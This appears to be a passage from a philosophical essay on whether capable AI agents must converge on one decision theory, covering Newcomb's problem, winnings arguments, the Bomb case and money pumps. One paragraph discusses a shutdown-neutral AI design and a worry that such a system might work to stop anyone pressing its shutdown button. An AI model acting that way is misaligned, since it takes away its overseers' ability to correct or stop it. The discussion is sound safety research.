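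Armstrong replied that some decision theories could be worse than others without any of them being the best. He compared them to systems of mathematical axioms, some of which are contradictory, though this does not imply that there is a best system. He also argued that all the philosophical progress he could see concerned how to make better decisions given a goal, not which goals to have. He accepted that Dai's argument was slight evidence against his thesis.

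Armstrong's defence of orthogonality for goals makes orthogonality for decision theories look less secure. If philosophical reflection improves decisions but not goals, it could lead capable agents to abandon some decision theories while keeping whatever goals they have. But his point about axioms suggests that several theories might survive this reflection.

All this assumes that highly capable agents would have philosophical ability. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, includes the question of whether AI systems' philosophical competence will inevitably lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. If it can lag far behind, an agent might excel at all three and never question the decision rule it started with.

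An agent with philosophical ability would also not accept a conclusion just because humans find it attractive. Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a proposition from being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Similarly, a superintelligent agent could understand every argument for one-boxing and still reject them all if they were unsound.

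### Criteria and procedures

Even an agent that discovered the correct decision theory might have good reason not to follow it. Philosophers usually present decision theories as criteria for what makes an act rational, while people interested in building AI systems more often have in mind decision procedures, the processes a system uses to choose.

Suppose that CDT is the correct criterion and an engineer is building a machine to play Newcomb's game. The predictor will examine the machine's code before filling the boxes. Programming the machine to take one box will cause the predictor to put in the million. CDT therefore recommends building a machine that takes one box, although by the same criterion the machine will act irrationally in doing so. Some people who favour CDT as a criterion accept this, and think that AI systems should not always act as CDT recommends. Utilitarians make a similar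 distinction when they advise people to follow simple moral rules because calculating the consequences of every act would lead to worse results.

Critics of CDT object that it can recommend adopting a different procedure. CDT's defenders reply that a criterion can be correct even if trying to follow it has bad effects. They add that updateless theories have a worse problem, because they sometimes recommend an act that the agent knows will leave her worse off, as in counterfactual mugging. The two sides have different intuitions about which problem is more serious, and some people doubt that there is a single correct criterion.

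Decision-theoretic orthogonality is a claim about the procedures agents follow. An agent that believes in CDT but has programmed itself to take one box no longer counts as a CDT agent in the relevant sense. Two agents could agree that CDT is the correct criterion and still adopt different procedures if only one of them expects to meet predictors. Conversely, an engineer who accepts CDT and one who accepts FDT might write almost the same program for a machine that will operate mostly among predictors.

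## Whether winnings can rank the theories

The simplest argument that intelligence rules out some decision theories is that intelligent agents win. If followers of one theory reliably end up richer than followers of another, a sufficiently intelligent agent should notice and adopt the more profitable theory. One-boxers nearly always leave Newcomb's problem with the million, and they have long taunted two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", which Lewis discussed in a 1981 paper.

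Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’*, set out the argument behind the taunt roughly as follows:

1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers get more on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see this in advance.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse.

They conclude that it is rational to take one box. Defenders of CDT accept the first two steps, but deny that one-boxers do better because they choose better. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, warns against supporting the conclusion with the premise that a rational agent maximises expected return. Expected return in this sense is what EDT's formula calculates, so the premise assumes that EDT is right. He thinks it fairer to read the argument as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer, and the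 best explanation is supposed to be that EDT gives them good advice.

### What the comparison holds fixed

The standard reply is that one-boxers are richer because they had better opportunities. Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave this reply in 1978, and Lewis and James Joyce later endorsed it.

Wells illustrates the reply with a game in which an observer looks at the agent's eyes the day before and puts $1 million in the opaque box if they are blue. Suppose blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both. The blue-eyed players become much richer, although each leaves $1,000 behind for no reason. Even EDT recommends taking both boxes here, because an agent who knows her eye colour learns nothing about the contents from her own choice. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar. If the predictor relies on a brain scan, one-boxers are rich because the predictor rewards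 people with a certain kind of brain.

The figures depend on which players one compares. Imagine 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers facing a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

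Overall, one-boxers average $979,000 more than two-boxers. But two-boxers get $1,000 more among people with a full box, and also among people with an empty one. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2019) presents the dispute as a conversation between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, who each imagine playing the game many times. The one-boxer compares her average over the games she should expect with the two-boxer's average over the games he should expect. The two-boxer instead compares how each would do in the same series of games. In the series that a two-boxer should expect, the opaque box is full 1 per cent of the time, so taking both boxes would earn $11,000 a game and taking one would earn $10,000. In the series that a one-boxer should expect, taking both would earn $991,000 a game and taking one would earn $990,000. The two-boxer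 concludes that a rational agent earns as much as she can in whatever series she faces, even if someone else's series contains more money.

Both sides could agree that a fair comparison should vary only the agent's choice and whatever that choice makes a difference to. They would still disagree about whether the choice makes a difference to the contents of the box, since it provides evidence about the contents but does not cause them. So the argument from riches will persuade only people who already deny that making a difference means causing, and the reply to that argument depends on accepting that it does.

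Ahmed argues that the opportunity defence of two-boxing conflicts with a common view of Frankfurt cases. In these cases, someone stands ready to intervene if a person is about to choose differently, but never has to. Many philosophers think that the person had no opportunity to do otherwise, and Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this must give up the opportunity defence. A defender of CDT can still reject this view of Frankfurt cases, as some philosophers do for other reasons.

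Even if the reply succeeds, it defends the CDT agent's choice without making her any richer. In a world full of Newcomb predictors, an agent that wants money will get less of it by following CDT. The claim that equally capable agents do about equally well with any decision theory is therefore false in that world. But to rank the theories generally on this basis, we would need a reason to judge them by that world instead of another.

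Winnings can also count against EDT. Wells considers a version of Newcomb's problem with a 90 per cent reliable predictor, in which the agent can look inside the opaque box for free or pay to choose without looking. An EDT agent who looked would take both boxes whatever she saw, so she can expect only $101,000 if she looks. If she doesn't look, she will take only the opaque box and can expect $900,000. She would therefore pay up to $799,000 to avoid free information. Someone who looked and still took only the opaque box would average $900,000 without paying anything. Wells calls this behaviour insane, but an updateless agent would do much the same. Anyone who defends EDT by using winnings to refute CDT has to explain why they don't also refute EDT.

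Gallow's one-boxer says that people who could see what was in the boxes faced a different choice because they had different evidence, so their winnings shouldn't be compared with hers. But once she excludes some comparisons, a two-boxer can reasonably ask why comparisons between people with full boxes and people with empty ones should count.

### Games that make EDT agents poorer

Lewis looked for a case that would turn the taunt against one-boxers and concluded that there was none, but Frank Arntzenius proposed one in 2008. Schwarz notes that Arntzenius also gave a second case in which EDT agents do worse than followers of some other rule. That case is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where CDT agents do just as badly.

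In Arntzenius's new case, the Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90 per cent of their games. Before each game, the agent must either bet on the Yankees, risking $2 to win $1, or bet on the Red Sox, risking $1 to win $2. A perfect predictor first tells her whether she will win her bet. If she is going to win, the Red Sox bet pays $2 instead of $1. If she is going to lose, it costs her $1 instead of $2. An EDT agent therefore always backs the Red Sox, while Arntzenius thought that a CDT agent would always back the Yankees. Their average results per game would be:

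- Red Sox: 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70
- Yankees: 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = +$0.70

Ahmed and Price reply that the example is "subtly incoherent". Wells explains that it mixes two points of view. Before the predictor speaks, an EDT agent also expects the Yankees bet to do better, so EDT does not recommend the Red Sox. Afterwards, EDT recommends the Red Sox, but people who then bet on them do better than others who heard the same prediction.

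Wells adds that a CDT agent who understands herself cannot be sure that she will back the Yankees. Suppose the predictor tells her that she will lose her bet. If she expects to back the Yankees, she should conclude that the Yankees will lose, which makes the Red Sox the better bet. She would pay a small fee to silence the predictor for the whole series if she could. An EDT agent would do the same, and the two would finish with equal winnings.

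Wells designed his own game to avoid these problems. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000, which gets her nothing extra. Once the coin has settled the contents, a predictor forecasts whether she will buy, and sets a light:

- If the box contains the cheque and he expects her to take it for free, he turns the light on.
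- If it contains the invoice and he expects her to buy it, he turns the light off.
- In the other two cases, he tosses another coin to decide.

The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose she thinks the predictor is perfect, looks, and finds the light on. If she buys, he must have expected that, and he would have turned the light off if the box had contained the invoice. The light is on, so the box must contain the cheque, and she makes $3,000. If she takes the box for free, he must have expected that instead. He would then have turned the light on for certain if the box contained a cheque, but tossed a coin if it contained an invoice, so the chance of a cheque is 1 ÷ (1 + ½), or two-thirds. She expects ⅔ × $6,000 − ⅓ × $4,000, or about $2,667. The same reasoning gives the other figures that an EDT agent would use.

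| | Take the box for free | Buy the box |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the light | +$1,000 | −$2,000 |
| Light on | +$2,667 | +$3,000 |
| Light off | −$4,000 | −$3,667 |

An EDT agent who looks will therefore buy the box whether the light is on or off. She can foresee this, and she expects buying to cost her $2,000 on average, so she pays the $2,000 fee and then takes the box for free. She loses an average of $1,000 a game. A CDT agent never buys because buying leaves her $3,000 worse off whatever the box contains. She has no reason to avoid the light, and she gains an average of $1,000. A fair coin determines what each of them finds in the box, so Wells argues that they have equal opportunities and that the EDT agent is poorer because of her own decisions.

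A defender of EDT might say that the EDT agent loses money because she can't commit in advance to not buying the box. Wells replies that the CDT agent can't commit in advance either, so this can't explain why only the EDT agent loses money.

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed (2020) denies that Wells has described a single decision problem in which Wells's claim is true. He derives four possible problems from Wells's example and argues that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each, though the EDT agents usually have better opportunities. He also offers a case in which CDT agents have the same opportunities as EDT agents but end up poorer.

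One of his complaints is that the two agents are not in the same position when they decide whether to look, because each knows which theory she will follow later. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, thinks this objection would also apply to Newcomb's problem, where a one-boxer expects a full box and a two-boxer expects an empty one. If different starting beliefs make a comparison unfair, the original argument against CDT fails as well.

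Weatherson also devised a game that avoids Ahmed's complaint. A player sees how a fair coin landed and announces "up" or "down". A demon, who has predicted her strategy but cannot see the coin, then guesses how it landed. If her strategy is to announce different things for heads and tails, her announcement tells him the answer. If she always announces the same thing, he has to guess at random. Her payoffs are:

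| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "down" | 0 | 44 |

Everyone announces "up" on heads. On tails, an EDT agent announces "down". She expects the demon to have predicted this and to guess correctly, which pays her 44. Announcing "up" would make him guess at random and pay her 34 on average. Her average over heads and tails is 42.

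Causal theories disagree about what to do on tails because the better announcement depends on what the demon predicted. If he predicted "up", announcing "up" pays 34 and "down" pays 22. If he predicted "down", announcing "up" pays 40 and "down" pays 44. The version of CDT that Gallow defends favours "up" because its two payoffs add up to 74, against 66 for "down". The demon then always guesses at random, and the player averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) ÷ 4 = 127.

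Weatherson does not think this vindicates Gallow's theory. If the payoff of 400 were below 60, the EDT agent would end up richer. That payoff is available only on heads, where both agents announce "up" anyway, so it is irrelevant to the only choice they disagree about. Changing it can still reverse their ranking because total winnings reflect which theory it would have been best to adopt from the start. EDT and CDT assess individual acts, so Weatherson argues that defenders of EDT cannot consistently use such totals against CDT. He leaves open whether a theory like FDT can.

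### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers get more utility. They accept that no theory can do best in every situation. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet. It does badly in most situations, but its followers would prosper if a reliable predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else.

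They therefore limit the comparison to "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem. By this standard, a predictor who scans people's brains and fines anyone who follows CDT is unfair. They count Newcomb's predictor as fair because she cares only about whether people take one box, not how they decide. They know of no fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

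Yudkowsky and Soares also identify a difficulty with their definition of fairness. Suppose a machine runs a copy of an FDT agent and punishes any agent that makes the same choice as the copy. The punishment depends only on what agents do, so the problem seems fair, yet an FDT agent always loses. Yudkowsky and Soares think an FDT agent's result here should be compared with a CDT agent's result in a game that punishes matching a CDT agent, but they have no general method for finding such counterparts.

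The same design works against any theory that gives a definite answer. A machine applies the theory to a choice between two buttons, then pays $1,000 to anyone who presses the button the theory doesn't recommend. The theory's followers never get paid, while followers of any theory that recommends the other button always do. So no theory's followers do at least as well as everyone else in every environment, even if the environment responds only to their acts.

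Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the fairness condition is not neutral either, because its meaning varies with what counts as an outcome "depending" on behaviour. If evidential dependence is enough, EDT will often do better than FDT. If only causal dependence counts, Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the result also depends on box contents that the agent cannot affect. FDT's record looks good on a third reading, which Schwarz considers tailored to it.

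Schwarz also objects that success can be measured in more than one way. FDT agents do better on average than CDT agents in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, because they usually find the large box full. But among agents who find it full, those who follow CDT leave with $1,000 more. Replying to a reader, Schwarz accepted that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He thinks a better test is which theory gets better results across many decision problems, however the agents came to face them, but he admits that he cannot prove this is the right test.

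Schwarz offers a case in which FDT agents seem to do worse even on average. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but would rather be miserable than never have existed. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. A CDT agent in his position stays childless and has a much better life. A defender of FDT could object that this comparison leaves out the men who were never born because their fathers chose to stay childless.

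### The Bomb case

William MacAskill challenges FDT's claim to success more directly in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He proposes the principle of "Guaranteed Payoffs", under which an agent who is certain of each option's outcome should choose the best option.

In his example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death if she takes it. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand box. If she had predicted the left-hand box, she would have put no bomb in it. The predictor makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and she left a note explaining all this. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another predictor.

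CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100, while FDT recommends taking the bomb. The FDT agent reasons that if her procedure's answer were "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and there would be no bomb. MacAskill considers this much worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends, and thinks it is hard to maintain that a theory with this result gets its followers the most utility.

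In a comment on the critique, Abram Demski proposes judging policies as an updateless agent would, before any observation. An agent that always goes left meets a bomb once in 10<sup>24</sup> games and otherwise pays nothing. An agent that always goes right pays $100 every time. Going left is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is as bad as losing more than $10<sup>26</sup>. Demski adds that anyone who poses a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, because otherwise there is no overall result to compare.

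MacAskill objects to scoring choices by the agent's earlier beliefs. If someone used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches but has since learned that she prefers hummus, she should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that she can, because the best policy by her earlier beliefs is to take whichever filling she turns out to like. Following the best earlier policy amounts to responding to new evidence in ordinary cases like this, but not in the Bomb case.

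The original case does not specify whether the predictor's simulation of the agent also saw a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026) removes this ambiguity by stipulating that the predictor predicted what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. FDT still recommends going left in this version.

This dispute again depends on which agents we compare. If we compare everyone who plays the game, FDT agents save $100 with near certainty. If we compare only those who find a bomb, FDT agents burn to death and everyone else loses $100. Demski's test assumes that we should compare all players, while MacAskill's principle assumes that we should compare only those who find a bomb.

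### What winnings can rule out

Winnings count against some rules even if we don't assume EDT, CDT or FDT. In Wells's game without the predictor and the light, an agent who buys the box loses an average of $2,000, and one who takes it for free gains $1,000. Both have the same chance of finding a cheque, and all three theories agree that buying is a mistake. They would also agree that a rule that regularly recommended such purchases made its followers poorer. Alphabetical decision theory would do the same in most everyday problems, unless its followers lived among predictors who rewarded them. EDT, CDT and FDT all pass this test because they agree in these cases.

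Any ranking of the three theories again depends on the mix of situations an agent faces. MacAskill illustrates this by asking which theory he would want his child to follow. He would prefer one theory if she might meet predictors, another if he already knew what they had put in her boxes, and anything but FDT if people burned its followers at the stake.

The size of the stakes matters as well. An EDT agent averages $979,000 more than a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem and, if Wells's game works as he describes, $2,000 less in that game. An agent who played Newcomb's game once would have to play Wells's 490 times before CDT became the more profitable theory, and different prizes would change that number. An engineer who knew which games a machine would play could choose its decision theory on this basis. But we cannot tell which games an agent will play just from knowing that it is highly intelligent,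 so we cannot tell which of the three theories would make it richest.

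## Money pumps and what they rule out

Anyone who ranks decision theories by winnings has to choose which agents to compare and which games they should play. An argument from sure loss avoids both choices, because it shows that an agent ends up with something she herself likes less than what she could have had. The main arguments of this kind use money pumps. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves her with less than she could have kept for certain.

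If these arguments work, they could exclude many decision theories at once. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences between lotteries fit expected utility theory exactly when they satisfy certain axioms. In a common modern version there are four:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
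- **Independence:** if she prefers A to B, she prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when both lotteries otherwise yield the same thing.
- **Continuity:** if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between them.

If expected utility theory cannot reproduce an agent's choices, the agent must violate at least one of these. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends the first three with money pumps and the fourth with something close to one. He requires that the agent know all the offers in advance, because someone who loses money to a better-informed trader may have nothing wrong with her preferences.

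### Cyclic preferences

The oldest example of a money pump dates from 1955. An academic can have one of three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B because the title is better and the pay only slightly lower, and she prefers B to C for the same reason. But she prefers C to A because an extra $1,000 matters more to her than the better title. She holds contract A, and the dean charges $1 for each exchange.

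| | She gives up | She receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trade | A | C | $1 |
| Second trade | C | B | $2 |
| Third trade | B | A | $3 |

She now has the contract she started with and $3 less, and the dean can begin again.

This wouldn't work on someone who thought ahead. Suppose she knows that the dean will make at most these three offers, and will stop as soon as she refuses one. She can use backward induction, working out what she would do at the last offer and reasoning back from there. At the third offer, she would pay to exchange B for A. So if she accepted the second offer, she would end up with A and be $3 poorer, while if she refused it, she would have C and be only $1 poorer. She prefers C, so she would refuse. The first offer is therefore a choice between getting C for $1 and keeping A. She chooses C, and she could not have got it for less.

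To catch an agent with foresight, Gustafsson uses a pump that he and Wlodek Rabinowicz published in 2020. In terms of the contracts, the dean makes these offers in order, and stops when she accepts one:

1. She can pay $1 to keep A.
2. She can exchange A for B, free of charge.
3. She can exchange A for C, free of charge.

At the third offer, she would take C because she prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and keeping A for $1. She prefers A even at that price, so she pays, although she could have kept the same contract for nothing by refusing all three offers.

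An alternative design, in which the dean repeats the offers she refuses, is less convincing because it assumes that she would still trust her own rationality after acting irrationally. The 2020 version doesn't need that assumption because each choice that backward induction recommends ends the series. With extra rounds, the loss can exceed $1,000,000.

One objection is that paying the $1 is sensible. She knows that if she refuses, she will trade A away later, so she can't keep A without paying. Gustafsson accepts that the payment is rational given her preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because they are why she can't rely on herself to keep A.

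His argument makes several assumptions:

- The agent uses backward induction, and trusts herself to choose rationally at any point she could reach without an irrational choice.
- If she prefers X to Y, she would still prefer X at some small cost.
- Whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen, and not on options that have gone. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
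- It is irrational knowingly to pay for something one could have kept for free.
- The series of offers is possible.
- Preferences that would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation are irrational in every situation, however unlikely the first one is.

He also needs to limit what she can care about. Otherwise she might prefer A less $1 to B in general, but prefer B to "A less $1, when I could have kept A for free". Her preferences would then contain no cycle, and she would refuse to pay. Gustafsson answers that it is irrational to care for its own sake about having missed an opportunity. He acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of rationality. His answer is also awkward for anyone who accepts Bostrom's thesis about goals. If a highly intelligent agent could care only about counting grains of sand, it could presumably also care about never having paid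 for what was free, and the dean would then get no money from it, even if philosophers thought its preferences irrational.

### Gaps in preference

An agent with incomplete preferences is harder to exploit. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, imagines someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, even if a dollar is added to the egg. She starts with the egg and the dollar, and someone offers her the album in exchange. She has no preference between them, so she may accept. He then offers her the egg alone for the album, and again she may accept. She would then have the egg without the dollar, which she likes less than what she started with, although neither trade went against her preferences.

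Her preferences would equally have allowed her to refuse either trade, so they don't force her into this loss. Thornley proposes that she never choose an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down, which guarantees that she avoids the loss. Under this policy, once she has given up A-plus, she won't accept A, so she keeps the album.

Thornley also argues that this policy never makes her act against a preference, provided her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can use backward induction. Suppose she has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. If Y is worse than X, the policy rules it out and she must take Z. This would go against her preferences only if she preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Y and Z would both be worse than X, and she would have foreseen that and kept X.

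Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump that is meant to force an agent with gaps to pay. Suppose she holds the egg and $2, and that differences of a dollar or two never give her a preference between egg and album. Someone makes four offers in order, and stops when she accepts one:

1. Pay $1, keeping the egg and $1.
2. Pay $2, keeping only the egg.
3. Exchange everything for the album and $1.
4. Exchange everything for the album alone.

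At the fourth offer, she might take the album or keep the egg and $2, since she prefers neither to the other. Refusing the third offer therefore risks leaving her with only the album, and can't get her anything she prefers to the album and $1, which she would have if she accepted. Gustafsson argues that she should avoid a risk with no compensating advantage, so she would accept the third offer. At the second offer, she might then accept and have only the egg, or refuse and end up with the album and $1. Refusing the first offer therefore risks leaving her with only the egg, and can't get her anything she prefers to the egg and $1. So she accepts the first offer and pays $1, although she could have kept the egg and $2 by refusing all four offers.

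Thornley's policy blocks this pump too. If she refused the album and $1, she would not later accept the album alone, so she would keep the egg and $2. Nor would she accept the egg alone after refusing the egg and $1. Refusing the first offer is now safe, because it can lead only to the egg and $2 or to the album and $1, and she considers neither worse than the egg and $1.

The disagreement is about decision-tree separability. By the fourth offer, the album with the dollar is no longer available, and Gustafsson sees no reason why having refused it should matter. He considers a similar rule, that an agent keeps to her plan unless she prefers to depart from it. He accepts that his argument would fail if rationality required this rule, but he thinks it doesn't. Thornley asks whether advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences, which is a different question and more relevant to decision-theoretic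 orthogonality. An agent that follows the policy will avoid the loss whether or not rationality requires the policy, so the completeness pump seems to rule out little.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, supports this with formal results. Under his rule, the agent chooses among the plans that are acceptable to her now, excluding any that was worse than another of them at an earlier stage. He proves that an agent who combines this rule with backward induction never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when she is uncertain what will happen. The proof does not require her preferences to be fully transitive, only that no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference.

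Such an agent might still come to behave as if her preferences were complete. Each refusal limits what she may do later, so a long series of choices could fill the gaps in her preferences. Petersen argues that this does not happen when she knows what choices lie ahead, because picking a plan does not show that she preferred it. She might choose B from a set containing A, A-plus and B, then choose A-plus from the same set next time. If unforeseen options appear, some gaps may close in practice, but only up to a limit. If she can rank options within groups but not across them, the choice between the best members of different groups stays open, however many choices she makes.

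John Wentworth objected in the comments that the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so the gaps disappear immediately. The objection matters because Thornley has proposed using gaps to build AI systems that do not resist shutdown. A system with no preference between futures in which its shutdown button is pressed at different times would have no reason to spend resources influencing the button. Wentworth feared that the system might pick a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then work to prevent anyone from pressing it. Petersen replied that the proposal requires the system to find several plans acceptable at the start, and that the proposal also includes further conditions to stop the system from interfering with the button.

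Avoiding pumps also leaves open how an agent with gaps should gamble. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which contains the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left-hand box. That box now offers the same chances of egg and album as the other, plus a dollar, which seems a good reason to prefer it. But however the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the boxes' actual contents, so not preferring the left-hand box also seems permissible. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend the first view in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. So there are rival decision theories for agents with gaps, just as there are for agents without them.

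### The dispute over coherence theorems

Thornley examined the "coherence theorems" that writers on AI safety usually cite and found that none of them shows that an agent must either act as an expected-utility maximiser or be liable to choose strategies that are worse by its own preferences than others it could have chosen. These writers have often claimed that the theorems do show this, and that mathematics therefore already settles the matter.

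| Theorem or argument | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility theory | Any link to losses |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose beliefs break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms have the structure of probabilities | Losses and preferences |
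| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities | An argument for completeness and transitivity, which it assumes |

One commenter responded by proving a small theorem of the kind Thornley seemed to say did not exist. Let pay(*w*, *v*) be the amount an agent would pay to move from world *w* to world *v*, and suppose that the payments around a closed circuit of worlds never add up to more than zero. Then

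if pay(w₁, w₂) > 0 and pay(w₂, w₃) > 0, then pay(w₃, w₁) < 0

If the last payment were zero or more, the total around the circuit would be positive, and someone could pump money from the agent by leading it around. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, which is much less than expected utility theory requires. The commenter had also acknowledged that the set-up assumes completeness, because it gives the agent a price for every pair of worlds.

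By the end, the two agreed about the mathematics but not about whether earlier writers had made a mistake. The commenter thought an informal summary of a theorem need not mention every assumption. Yudkowsky had used "coherence theorem" more loosely in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, for results that link avoiding a particular kind of self-defeating behaviour to having a particular kind of consistency. There are many coherence theorems in that sense. But whether a capable agent must maximise expected utility still depends on disputable assumptions like Gustafsson's.

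### Weighting for risk

Some agents have complete and transitive preferences but violate independence. The Allais paradox is the standard example. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. In each pair, the expected utility of the safer option minus that of the riskier one is

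0.11 × U($1m) − 0.10 × U($5m) − 0.01 × U($0)

so an expected-utility maximiser who chooses the safer option in one pair must choose it in the other.

In 2013 the philosopher Lara Buchak defended a theory that allows such preferences, known as risk-weighted expected utility. For a gamble with two outcomes, where *p* is the chance of the better one, its value is

REU = U(worse) + r(p) × [U(better) − U(worse)]

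The function *r* represents the agent's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the agent is cautious, and an even chance of doing better gets a weight of only 1/4. With more than two outcomes, she weights each improvement by the square of her chance of doing at least that well. Suppose nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2.

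| Lottery | Expected utility | Risk-weighted value with p² |
|---|---|---|
| $1m for certain | 1 | 1 |
| 10% $5m, 89% $1m, 1% nothing | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| 11% $1m, otherwise nothing | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| 10% $5m, otherwise nothing | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The risk-weighted agent makes both of the popular choices.

Her difficulties begin when she has to choose in stages. Suppose her utility is proportional to money and she is about to toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wins $100. If it lands tails, she can either take $30 or toss again for $100 or nothing. Before the first toss, she values the two plans as follows:

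- Toss again after tails: (¾)² × $100 = $56.25
- Take the $30 after tails: $30 + (½)² × $70 = $47.50

She plans to toss again. But if the first toss lands tails, the second is worth only (½)² × $100 = $25 to her, so she takes the $30 and abandons her plan. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would toss again, as planned.

The change of mind makes her exploitable. Before the first toss, someone offers, for $5, to commit her to a second toss if the first lands tails. She foresees that she would otherwise take the $30. The commitment is worth $51.25 to her after the fee, and going ahead without it is worth $47.50, so she pays. If she had refused and kept to her plan, she would have faced the same gamble and had $5 more however the coins landed.

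Gustafsson uses a pump with this structure against violations of independence. He notes that Buchak's theory respects stochastic dominance, so the agent's fault does not show up in any single choice between lotteries. The pump does not assume completeness, although Gustafsson needs completeness to defend the stronger form of independence that expected utility theory requires. A policy like Thornley's would not protect the agent, because after tails she strictly prefers the $30.

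### Keeping to a plan

She could still avoid the fee by being resolute. Resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen developed in the 1980s, means following a plan even if, without it, one would choose differently when the time came. A resolute agent refuses to pay the $5 and tosses again after tails, giving up $30 for a gamble she by then values at $25.

Gustafsson argues that resoluteness loses its appeal once someone explains how it works. If the agent still prefers the $30 after tails, choosing the second toss as planned is irrational, because her preferences are supposed to take account of everything she cares about. If adopting the plan changed her preferences, she avoided exploitation by giving up the preferences that exposed her to it, which suggests something was wrong with them. If adopting the plan made her unable to take the $30, she had a way of binding herself that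 the original problem did not include, and an exploiter could attach a cost to that as well. She might instead care about keeping to plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson thinks this is as irrational as caring about missed opportunities.

His first objection also applies to updateless decision theory. Petersen remarks that people working on AI alignment often discuss an informal version of resolute choice as "updatelessness". If an updateless agent weighted risk in Buchak's way, it would toss again after tails and have no reason to buy the binding arrangement. The pump therefore works only against agents that combine risk-weighting with a particular way of choosing over time. Ruling out the updateless version requires an independent argument for decision-tree separability, a principle that defenders of updatelessness reject.

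### How much coherence capability requires

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) examines an argument that uses money pumps to predict how artificial general intelligence will behave. According to this argument, an agent who violates any of the four axioms is exploitable, but highly capable systems will not be exploitable because their developers will work hard to make them competent. Such systems would therefore behave as if they were maximising expected utility.

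Bales rejects the first premise because nobody has found a money pump against agents who violate continuity. Such an agent might prefer A to B and B to C, but would rather have B for certain than accept any risk of C, however small, for the sake of A. If she faced a gamble that would almost certainly give her A but might give her C, she would pay a penny to have A for certain instead, even if the risk of C was 0.01 per cent or far smaller. She gets something for her penny, so the payment is not a sure loss, though it may look excessive. Bales doubts that capable systems would necessarily avoid such payments. If that is right, money pumps would not rule out a decision theory that gives absolute priority to avoiding one terrible outcome.

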